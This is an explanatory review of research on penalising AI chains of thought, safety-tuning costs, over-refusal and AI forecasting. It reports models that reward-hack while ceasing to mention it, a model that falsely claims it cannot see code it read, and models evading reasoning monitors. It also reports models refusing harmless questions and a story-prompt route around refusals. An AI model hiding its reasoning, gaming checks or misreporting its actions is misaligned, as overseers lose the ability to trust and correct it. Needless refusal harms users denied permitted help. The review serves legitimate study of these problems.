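To tell an unwritten thought from a lost one, researchers have to measure both what a model writes and what it does.

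### Google's small run

Models in training sometimes score well without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't do the job. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on how a model wrote about such shortcuts in its chain of thought. In the passage that Cheng quotes, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

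The model clearly still had the idea of taking shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them in the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The ones it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the ones it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model therefore still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so leaving shortcuts unmentioned can explain only part of the 61% drop in vocabulary. It may also have described each shortcut more briefly, or written less about shortcuts it considered and rejected.

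Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty did not take the reasoning into account. In that run, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the other run. It is less clear whether that pressure also caused the extra hacking, because the passage gives no hacking rate for the comparison run, and a model may hack more as training continues anyway. The passage also gives no score for honest work, so this run is weak evidence about competence, though it is good evidence about candour.

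The result fits an earlier finding, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that models under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore put no direct pressure on the chains of thought of the two gpt-oss models.

Developers don't always avoid such pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's report that its reward function accidentally had access to about 8% of chains of thought in training that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research adds that later models could partly inherit the resulting habits if their first examples of reasoning come from the affected models. Some released models have therefore been under pressure of this general kind, though nothing suggests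 that it penalised talk of harm or loss in particular.

### When a penalty on the answer changes the reasoning

A penalty can affect the chain of thought without being applied to it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), a research note on experiments with the small open model Qwen3-4B, describes three cases. In each, the researchers rewarded the model for solving a puzzle and penalised something in its final answer, but did not score its chain of thought.

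The simplest puzzle lists some objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and gives the effect of each on a detector. The model has to work out whether a new object will set the detector off. The researchers deducted points whenever the model used the word "detector" in its answer. In some runs the word also disappeared completely from the chain of thought.

The other two experiments tested whether the model could still act on a thought it no longer wrote down. The model had to find the largest connected group of ones in a grid of zeros and ones, then submit its size to a checking program. The researchers had secretly changed the stored answer, so a correct count always failed. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer in the program's code or alter the program.

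In one of these experiments, the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the name under which the program stored the answer. The phrase almost vanished from the chain of thought, but the model usually wrote "answer" instead and passed as often as before. Someone searching only for "ground truth" could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped thinking about the stored answer.

In the other, a second language model judged whether the explanation in the answer talked about reading the checking program. This test was harder to pass by rewording the explanation. Early in training, the model openly mentioned in its chain of thought that it had read the code. Later, it tried the puzzle again without mentioning the code. In most attempts, it also claimed in its explanation that it couldn't see the code, even though it read the code in the same turn.

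The researchers suggest two reasons why the penalty spread. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned for one can carry over to the other. The answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so training reinforces reasoning that never mentions the code because it makes an answer that doesn't mention it more likely. Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer sometimes kept "detector" in the chain of thought, but results varied widely between runs.

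If this happens in larger models, a safety reward like GPT-5's, which scores only the final response, could also lead the model to leave things out of its reasoning. Google's comparison run gives a reason to doubt this, since mentions of hacking held steady when the penalty did not cover the chain of thought. Commenters on the research note had predicted that a larger model would separate its reasoning from its answer more sharply, so the penalty would spread less to the reasoning. It is uncertain whether size explains the difference, because the two teams used different tasks and penalties.

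### What happened to performance

The experiment with the judge also produced the result most relevant to planning. The model passed 93.8% of the time without the penalty and 82.6% with it. Since an honest count always failed, a pass almost always meant that the model had used the stored answer or altered the program. The model therefore still thought of one of these workarounds in most attempts, but its failure rate nearly tripled, from 6.2% to 17.4%.

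Longer training restored some of the penalised model's performance. It passed 87% of the time after 40,000 practice attempts, up from the 10,000 used in the shorter runs. On the judge's scale from 0 to 1, talk of reading the code in the chain of thought had fallen from about 0.32 to 0.13 in the shorter runs, and it fell to 0.05 in the longer one. The model apparently learned to manage without writing the thought down, because otherwise its performance should have fallen along with the mentions. The researchers gave no pass rate for an unpenalised model after 40,000 attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two would remain.

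The 11-point loss may not be a failure of reasoning. The judge penalised explaining the shortcut, so the model may sometimes have abandoned the shortcut, which is what a developer would want from a penalty on cheating. But nobody wants the officer's model to give up on the care home, and the same loss there would mean that some plans omit a necessary step.

The loss was probably small because reading a file takes one command and almost no working out, and because every practice attempt required the shortcut. A commenter proposed a harder version of the detector puzzle, in which several detectors respond to different properties and the final result depends on a combination of them. A model of this size would probably need to write out the intermediate results. Penalising words for those results would show whether it loses the ability to solve the puzzle or finds another way to keep track of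 them.

### Calmer replies in Gemma

None of those experiments involved distressing content. In the closest study, *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) examined replies that resemble emotional distress. They gave models impossible number puzzles and other questions, then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Gemma, an open model from Google, often responded with apologies, expressions of despair and eventually incoherent text. In eight-round conversations, a judge rated more than 70% of its replies as highly frustrated, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

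The researchers then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to such puzzles, teaching it to prefer the calm reply in each pair to the frustrated one. Across all their tests, highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. Scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

Training seems to have weakened the model's internal reaction, not just its written expression. Soligo and colleagues measured how strongly Gemma's middle layers favoured words for emotions while it processed frustrated conversations. On the same text, the average for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal before training and about 0.5 afterwards. Training only the later layers, closest to the output, did little to reduce the frustration. Changing those layers might have been enough if the model had only learned to keep frustration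 out of its text.

However, the training discouraged despair but not thinking about failure. One of the calm replies it rewarded includes the line "I am clearly struggling with this puzzle", followed by an analysis of why the puzzle might be impossible. Another points out an arithmetic mistake in an earlier attempt. Training that removes panic but keeps the search for what went wrong could benefit an emergency planner. The unchanged test scores are therefore weak evidence that penalising discussion of failure itself would be just as harmless. The training also applied to visible replies, not to a separate chain of thought, and Soligo and colleagues warn that a more capable model might learn to hide states such as despair instead.

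Training did not remove the reaction completely. When the researchers made the trained model continue from partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. Training had mostly stopped the model from starting frustrated replies, but the model could still continue one. Similarly, a planner with a trained aversion might never raise the night-time flood itself, but reason well about it if the officer wrote the first sentence. An audit that begins every question with the distressing case would then miss the problem.

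Shah's follow-up, *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, compares training with editing the text alone. Shah's team rewrote Gemma's earlier replies in frustrated conversations to sound calm, then kept rejecting its answers. High frustration returned within five to seven turns, so editing the text had not changed how the model responded to rejection. Training on 1,868 examples of calm replies reduced the share of highly frustrated replies after 20 rejections to zero, from 62% on one set of prompts and 89% on the other. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall.

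The same training unintentionally raised Gemma's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 49% to 87%, although it consisted of calm answers to puzzles and ordinary questions. That is an improvement on those requests, but Shah's team did not test harmless requests that sound harmful, such as the officer's question about which breach would drown the most people. If refusals rose on those too, training for a calm tone would have made the model less useful for emergency planning, and neither the frustration scores nor MMLU would have shown it.

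### Telling a model to avoid a subject

Asking a model to keep something out of its reasoning is much cheaper than training it to, so researchers have tested requests on many more models. In 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words relevant to the problem or writing only in lowercase. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

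Larger models obeyed somewhat more often. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made models obey less often. One version of Olmo 3 became less than a tenth as likely to comply during training on mathematics. OpenAI's account gives no figure showing whether obeying made the answers worse. An overall accuracy score would not settle this, because models failed to obey in at least 84% of the chains of thought. Researchers would have to compare answers to the same problems with and without successful avoidance.

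In more recent results, models control their reasoning better. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on OpenAI's test than any other current model, and that Gemini models in general control their reasoning better than OpenAI's. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the institute's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

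The institute's other finding matters more for planning. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. Earlier models may have needed written reasoning to assign six buses to nine buildings, but the strongest models might now do it without any. A penalty on written reasoning should therefore harm their plans less than a weaker model's, though it would still leave the officer with less to check.

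### Steering away from a secret

An instruction to avoid a subject can also distort what the model writes instead. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each model a secret word and asked it to write a short story. They told it not to mention or hint at the word or, in a stricter version, to avoid any theme, image or word choice connected with it. A second model of the same kind then saw two stories and tried to pick the one written with a given secret, which it would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

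| Model | Told not to hint at the word | Told to avoid anything connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The secret word did not appear in any story. Under the milder instruction, its meaning usually came through. For example, a model given the secret "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Under the stricter instruction, most models strayed so far from the subject that the guesser picked the wrong story. Given the secret "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at high speed. The guesser was wrong about 91% of the time for GPT-5.4, so reversing its choices would usually have given the right answer.

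So a subject can influence a text that never mentions it. In an evacuation plan, a model steering away from drowning could write at length about traffic and shelters but little about the riverbank, which would look like a difference in emphasis. This is an extrapolation, because Holtzman and West studied stories and did not grade their quality. The effect also depended on how much freedom the task allowed. Under the milder instruction, short jokes revealed nothing about the unmentioned subject, and most models' five-paragraph essays revealed little. An evacuation plan with a fixed map and number of buses allows less freedom than a story does.

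### Why an instruction is weaker evidence than training

An instruction to avoid a subject mentions that subject, much as Wegner and colleagues mentioned a white bear when they told students not to think about one. A model with a trained aversion receives no such reminder. Some of the instructed models' behaviour, including the conspicuous avoidance, may therefore be a reaction to reading the word in the prompt.

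Training also gives a model thousands of attempts, and the reward strengthens those that avoid the penalty and still solve the task. A model that is only given instructions gets one attempt and keeps the habits it already had. This may be why Qwen3-4B, a very small model, could stop writing "detector" while much stronger models usually failed to follow OpenAI's instructions. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that a model's failure to follow instructions is a poor guide to how it would respond to a penalty in training. OpenAI lists direct training pressure on the chain of thought as a separate risk.

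The opposite mistake would be to take good answers from a model told to leave a subject out of its written reasoning as evidence that it would keep thinking about the subject after months of training that never rewarded the thought. Such answers would show only that the model can do without the writing. While it is following the instruction, it still has every reason to think about the subject if the task requires it.

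### Thoughts that the task does not reward

So far, the evidence suggests that penalising written reasoning makes it an unreliable record of the model's thinking, rather than removing the penalised thoughts. Google's model took more shortcuts while writing less about them, and Qwen3-4B kept most of its performance while its reasoning became much less open. But shortcuts are unusually likely to survive a penalty because they earn a reward. In the altered grid puzzle, a model that no longer thought of using the checking program got no reward for the task.

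Thinking about the night-time flood may not increase reward during training, for the same theoretical reasons that thoughts about rare disasters are vulnerable. Training would then not reinforce the thought even when it is unwritten. The thought could still persist if acting on it doesn't lower the plan's score, because the penalty applies only to writing it.

A penalty on written reasoning is therefore more likely to produce a sound plan with a misleading explanation than a blind spot when the problem is common and training rewards the model for solving it. These experiments are much less reassuring about rare disasters. They also don't show that a model would stop thinking of such disasters, because none of them penalised a thought that the training tasks seldom rewarded.

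A modest change to the grid puzzle would test this. The puzzle would call for a useful precaution, such as checking whether its file is damaged before using it, instead of offering a way to cheat. The researchers would penalise any writing about damage while training two models, one on files that are often damaged and one on files that almost never are. Since a model may neglect a rare problem even without a penalty, they would compare each model with another trained on the same files without one. They would then test all four models on damaged files. A model that still thought about damage but didn't write about it would still make the check. If the penalised model trained on rare damage skipped the check far more often than its unpenalised counterpart, and the other pair showed no such gap, the penalty would have removed a thought that the training tasks had seldom rewarded.

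## Experiments on safety tuning and general reasoning ability

Teaching a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can halve its scores in mathematics and science. Later experiments made models similarly safe with little or no loss of ability, so the damage comes from the training method, not from refusal itself. The damage affects subjects that have nothing to do with harm, so it isn't a blind spot.

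### What a thousand refusals did

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct, to reason step by step. They then trained it to imitate refusals of 1,000 harmful questions, in five passes through the set. They tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, every chain of thought is the same short text, followed by a flat refusal. In SafeChain, the chain of thought considers the question at length before the answer.

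The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test, and the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

| Version of the model | AIME24 (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | GPQA (science) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 16.7 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After learning to reason | 40.0 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
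| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 87.4 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on flat refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at all three tests than it was before it learned to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the average test score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning ability a *safety tax*.

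Two other models had similar losses on the science test. One of them, LIMO32B, lost 8 points after training on SafeChain and became no safer. Before the training, 29.5% of its answers were harmful, compared with 30.5% after.

Training on flat refusals may do more damage because the model repeats the same brief reasoning thousands of times and learns to reason briefly about everything. This would look like skipped reasoning, but on every subject.

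### Why a general loss is not a blind spot

A blind spot has to be specific to a subject, but the model trained on DirectRefusal would probably leave the care home out of the film-shoot plan too. The tests consist of mathematics and science problems, so they don't measure reasoning about distressing subjects.

For the same reason, good scores on these tests can't rule out a blind spot. Suppose two in every hundred questions required reasoning about deaths, and a model's accuracy on those fell from 60% to 30%. Its overall score would drop by only 0.6 points, which is easy to miss among ordinary differences between runs. A model that passes every mathematics test could still plan badly for a flood, so the remedies below are evidence only about general damage.

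### Training that keeps the ability

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage comes from making a model imitate text unlike its own. Developers usually get their example refusals from people or from another model. Xie and colleagues instead had the model they were going to train rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. They kept the original text wherever a rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, then trained the model on the resulting examples.

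*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own responses to harmful requests, and a separate model scored them. Using the model's own responses also keeps the training text close to its style.

The table compares both remedies with ordinary imitation. Reasoning is the average percentage correct on four tests. Safety is the percentage of safe responses in the experiments with rewritten examples, and the percentage of risky requests refused in the experiments with reinforcement learning. The safety scores from the two sets of experiments therefore can't be compared directly.

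| Model and remedy | Reasoning: before | Imitation | Remedy | Safety: before | Imitation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, rewritten examples | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 38.3 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-32B, rewritten examples | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 27.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| s1.1-7B, rewritten examples, few parameters trained | 57.8 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reinforcement learning | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 26 | 59 | 66 |
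| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 67.7 | 68.1 | 68.5 | 40 | 51 | 58 |

Rewriting the examples recovered about three quarters of the loss in the smaller s1.1 model and three fifths in the larger one, while safety fell by about 3 points. Xie and colleagues also trained on 600 examples and varied how many were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

The third row is the clearest evidence that refusing harmful requests does not inevitably damage reasoning. In that experiment, Xie and colleagues left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones. With rewritten examples, the model became almost completely safe and lost no reasoning ability.

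In the experiments with reinforcement learning, ordinary imitation did no damage on average either. Both teams used a set of examples called STAR-1. Imitating it lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment but caused no loss for the two models in Jia and colleagues' experiment. The models differed, and STAR-1 came from DeepSeek-R1, so its style should suit a model distilled from R1. Jia and colleagues also used a learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters) one tenth as large. When they used a different set of examples, R2D-R1, Qwen3-8B lost about 8 points. The safety tax therefore depends heavily on the examples and on how strongly developers train the model to imitate them.

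### Narrower reasoning on dangerous requests

One of Jia and colleagues' measurements is more relevant to pruning. When a reasoning model writes "wait", "but" or "alternatively", it is often about to consider another possibility. The researchers took passages containing such words from the untrained model's reasoning, had each version of the model read them, and measured how uncertain it was at those words. High uncertainty means the reasoning could branch in several directions.

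On harmful requests, the model's uncertainty fell by more than 60%, from 0.24 before safety training to 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, it fell by about 4%, from 3.12 to 3.00. The training that best preserved mathematical ability therefore narrowed the model's reasoning much more on harmful requests than on mathematics.

That is what a trained aversion would look like at the points where reasoning branches. It may also be what the developers want, since a model has little reason to explore several ways of helping someone commit fraud. Even without safety training, the model was far more certain on harmful requests than on mathematics. Repeating the measurement on legitimate questions about disasters would be worthwhile. If uncertainty also fell there, but only in the model with safety training, that model might be considering fewer of the ways that, for example,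 a dam can fail.

### Protecting some subjects and not others

Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of reasoning ability during training. At each step, their method computes one parameter change that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. For example, if a model had only two parameters, the safety change might be (−1, 2) and the reasoning change (1, 0). The −1 would undo progress in reasoning, so the method would apply (0, 2) instead, which still improves safety.

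On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 while general ability fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On one with 14 billion, safety rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and general ability from 73.4 to 73.8. The correction was only partly responsible for these results. Without it, the smaller model scored about 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and about 1 point lower on a coding test. Even ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety score lowered that model's general ability by less than 4 points.

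The method protects only the abilities that its reasoning tasks exercise, in this case mathematics, coding and questions from various academic fields. If the tasks don't require planning for deaths, the method won't prevent a safety change from weakening that ability. A developer could add evacuation problems to the set if someone could grade the plans well enough to notice when one leaves out a care home.

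### Refusals that spread to harmless questions

Even when safety training preserves a model's mathematical ability, the model often starts refusing harmless questions that sound harmful. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of such questions before safety training and 47.7% after it. Including harmless examples in the training reduced the rate to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original.

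Very little training is enough to create the habit. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from DirectRefusal, its safety score rose from 38.3% to 89.3%, but it answered only about half the harmless questions in one such test, down from all of them. The emergency officer's question about the deadliest breach is a harmless question of this kind.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced much of it to the stock sentence that usually opens example refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." An explanation of why the request is dangerous usually follows. They trained base models on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones. Some models were trained on refusals with both the stock sentence and the explanation, and others on refusals with only the explanation.

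Llama-3.1-8B answered 40% of harmless questions that sounded harmful when it was trained with the stock sentence, and 65% when it was trained only on explanations. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 52% and 76%. One of the questions was how to blow up a balloon. The Llama model trained with the stock sentence apologised and warned of potential harm, while the one trained only on explanations gave instructions.

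Dropping the sentence had little effect on safety. Both models answered openly harmful requests slightly more often, by at most 6 percentage points on either of two tests, but attempts to trick them succeeded about as often as before. Their average scores on six tests of general ability changed by less than a point. Explanations that named the particular danger worked better still. Llama answered 75% of the harmless questions after training on them, compared with 63% after training on generic ones.

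The stock sentence seems to do harm partly because it is always the same. When Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!", which is not a refusal, Llama still answered only 45% of the harmless questions. When they used 15 different wordings of the refusal, it answered 55%. A model may learn to link a fixed opening to single words in the request, since it can choose the opening without working out what the person wants.

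### An aversion tied to one word

Kim and Kim then tested whether they could create an aversion to a chosen word. They used harmful questions containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", and trained five models on the same 256 questions. In each model's training data, the stock sentence appeared only in the roughly 51 responses to questions containing that model's chosen word. The other responses contained only an explanation. The table shows how many of 50 harmless questions per word the models answered.

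| Word in the question | No stock sentences in training | Stock sentence tied to this word | Stock sentence tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For every word, the model trained to refuse on that word answered the fewest questions. The largest drop was 24 points, for "money", but only 6 of those points are specific to that word, because the rest also occurred in the models whose stock sentence was tied to a different word. The result for "shoot" is clearer because the other models hardly changed. With 50 questions per word, each figure is rough, but the same pattern in all five rows is unlikely to be due to chance.

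This experiment meets more of the conditions for a blind spot than the other safety-training experiments. The gap is specific, it repeats across questions, and models trained without that link mostly don't show it. But the models failed by refusing or evading short questions, which is withholding rather than bad planning. They also reacted to a word more than to a distressing subject, since many harmless questions with "shoot" have nothing to do with death. Researchers who test for blind spots should therefore check their harmless comparison tasks for trigger words, which can appear even in a task like clearing a valley for a film shoot.

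### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI's method for GPT-5, called safe completions, rewards safe partial answers, such as general guidance without the dangerous details. In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for a matched refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

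The improvement varied by type of request. An automatic grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe responses. On clearly malicious requests, the score rose by more than a point, because an explanation with alternatives counts as more helpful than a flat refusal. The gains were small on harmless and ambiguous requests, which would include an emergency planner's questions. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

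A partial answer can still leave a gap in a plan. When GPT-5 received the request about the pyrotechnic charge, it offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. It declined to calculate the probability of a misfire, which someone planning a safe display would need. It did state what it was leaving out, so a user could look for the figure elsewhere.

The later *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which questions the model refuses. An officer whose request for a casualty estimate was refused would get a better reply, but still no estimate.

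### Removing knowledge instead

Developers can also limit a model's abilities so that they rely less on teaching it to refuse. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company left cyberattack material out of the training. On a test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

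*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related data at two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Each test task supplied a program, its source code and a short hint, and the model had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Removing the data doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept most of the skill. General coding practice probably accounts for much of the remaining skill, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how it works.

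This kind of gap, where a model never learned a technique, differs from a trained aversion. Rewording the request won't help, but explaining the technique in the prompt may. A model that has learned to refuse can often do the task once the request is reworded, and explaining the technique might make it more likely to refuse.

For people doing protective work, missing knowledge can be a smaller problem than refusal. A network defender could still get help from the released Kimi model on most of these tasks if it answered, but would get none from a more skilled model that refused. But removing knowledge is a weak safeguard, because an attacker who downloaded the model would get the remaining 81% too.

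## What refusals and post-training do to a model's forecasts

At the end of 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human ones, on questions that include armed conflict. That would be hard to achieve if they routinely refused or hedged on grim subjects. Post-training changes the probabilities a model gives, but in different directions for different models, and no study has traced the change to refusal training.

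### How well models forecast now

In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance, compared with 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In another Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

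The other main test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own organisation, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the institute has to extrapolate from them. The institute accepts that this extrapolation gets less reliable over time. The Metaculus result doesn't have this weakness, because the people and the bots competed in the same season.

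Most of the leading entries are specialised systems that search for news and combine several forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. One of the two weak areas Alexander names is AI progress itself. In the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of several famous open questions in mathematics, during 2026, and AI then solved one. This error is specific to one subject and keeps recurring, but people make it too, so a trained aversion isn't needed to explain it.

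The other weak area is conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins the election. About a year ago, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Emergency planning depends heavily on conditional forecasts. For example, the officer below the dam needs to know how likely the sirens are to work if the dam fails at night. A good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model can estimate this well.

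### Missing, hedged and tilted forecasts

A model that avoids a subject could spoil a forecast by giving no probability, by staying close to 50% whatever the evidence, or by shifting its probabilities depending on whether the outcome is good or bad. These faults affect plans very differently, and the usual scoring methods are poor at detecting the most harmful one.

Forecasting tests often use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the average score is

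*(q − p)² + p(1 − p)*

The table applies this to the original dam example, in which the officer should move the beds at any estimate above about 2.2%.

| Forecast of failure | Average Brier score | Decision | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (accurate) | 0.090 | Move the beds | 75 |
| 50% (hedged) | 0.250 | Move the beds | 75 |
| 2% (tilted) | 0.096 | Leave the beds | 40 |

The hedged forecast has by far the worst score but leads to the right plan. The tilted forecast scores almost as well as the accurate one but loses 35 points. A forecasting contest would therefore catch a model that hedges about disasters long before it caught one that plays them down. Hedging does harm in other decisions, though. If a model gives every dam a 50% chance of failing, nobody can tell from its forecasts which one to repair first.

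A missing forecast has no Brier score, so a model's overall score depends on how researchers treat refusals. Leaving them out makes a model that refuses every hard question look better than it is, while counting them as wrong can make a model that refuses often look worse than one that guesses.

### When models would not give a number

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) used language models to turn news articles from 2020 to 2024 into 31,510 questions. They told the models they tested to give definite answers, but two Mistral models still refused roughly 10% to 30% of the true-or-false questions. Two other models refused under 5%, and the rest refused almost none.

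The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, and both Mistral models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The larger one, Mixtral-8x7B, got 36% of the questions about 2024 right. If it refused 28% of them, the highest refusal rate reported for it, it answered 72% and got half of those right, which is no better than guessing.

Dai and colleagues suggest that alignment training probably influenced the refusals. Their results also suggest that missing knowledge contributed, because refusals became more common for more recent events. When they gave Mixtral relevant news articles, its refusal rate fell from 14–28% to 3–15%, and when they gave it the article that contained the answer, the rate fell to 0.5–4.2%. An article about a flood is as grim as a question about one, so refusals caused by an aversion to grim subjects should have persisted. This evidence is indirect, though, because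 they don't report refusals by subject.

In an earlier experiment, models refused to make forecasts for reasons that had little to do with ability. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) describe tests they ran in spring 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data was supposed to end in September 2021. They asked about events in 2022, repeating each prompt 100 times. Both models refused every direct request for inflation and unemployment figures, but they supplied numbers for every month when asked to write a scene in which Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, told an audience the past year's figures.

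The story prompt also changed GPT-4's predictions for the Academy Awards. GPT-4 named the right Best Supporting Actor in 25 of 100 direct attempts and in all 100 stories, and the right Best Actor in 19 direct attempts and 97 stories. But the method often failed, and only 18 of 100 stories had the right Best Picture. When the speaker was an unnamed economist instead of Powell, the inflation figures were mostly wrong. Even with Powell as the speaker, they were closer to what consumers expected, according to a University of Michigan survey, than to actual inflation.

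In one version, the researchers first told the models that Russia had invaded Ukraine and that Western countries were leading an embargo on its oil and gas. GPT-4's inflation figures became lower and less accurate, although an embargo should push prices up. This looks a little like playing down bad news. But GPT-3.5's figures jumped in the month after the invasion, so the two models don't share a pattern.

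Near-perfect predictions of awards six months ahead are also suspicious. Pham and Cunningham tested whether the models knew about later events by asking for the 2022 college basketball semi-finalists and winning lottery numbers, and the models did not know them. The training data could still have included a few later articles about the Oscars.

They guess that OpenAI restricted direct forecasts because its terms of service prohibited uses such as unreviewed financial advice and gambling. They also consider that storytelling itself may improve predictions. Either way, the model was withholding an answer when it refused the direct request, since it produced figures when the request changed. The motive they propose is also liability rather than distress. GPT-4 did the same with a frightening medical question. When asked what a headache and blood in the urine might mean, it declined to diagnose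 and advised seeing a doctor. When asked to write the consultation as a scene from a play, it had the doctor mention kidney stones, infection and possibly cancer.

### Do models still avoid war, death and disaster?

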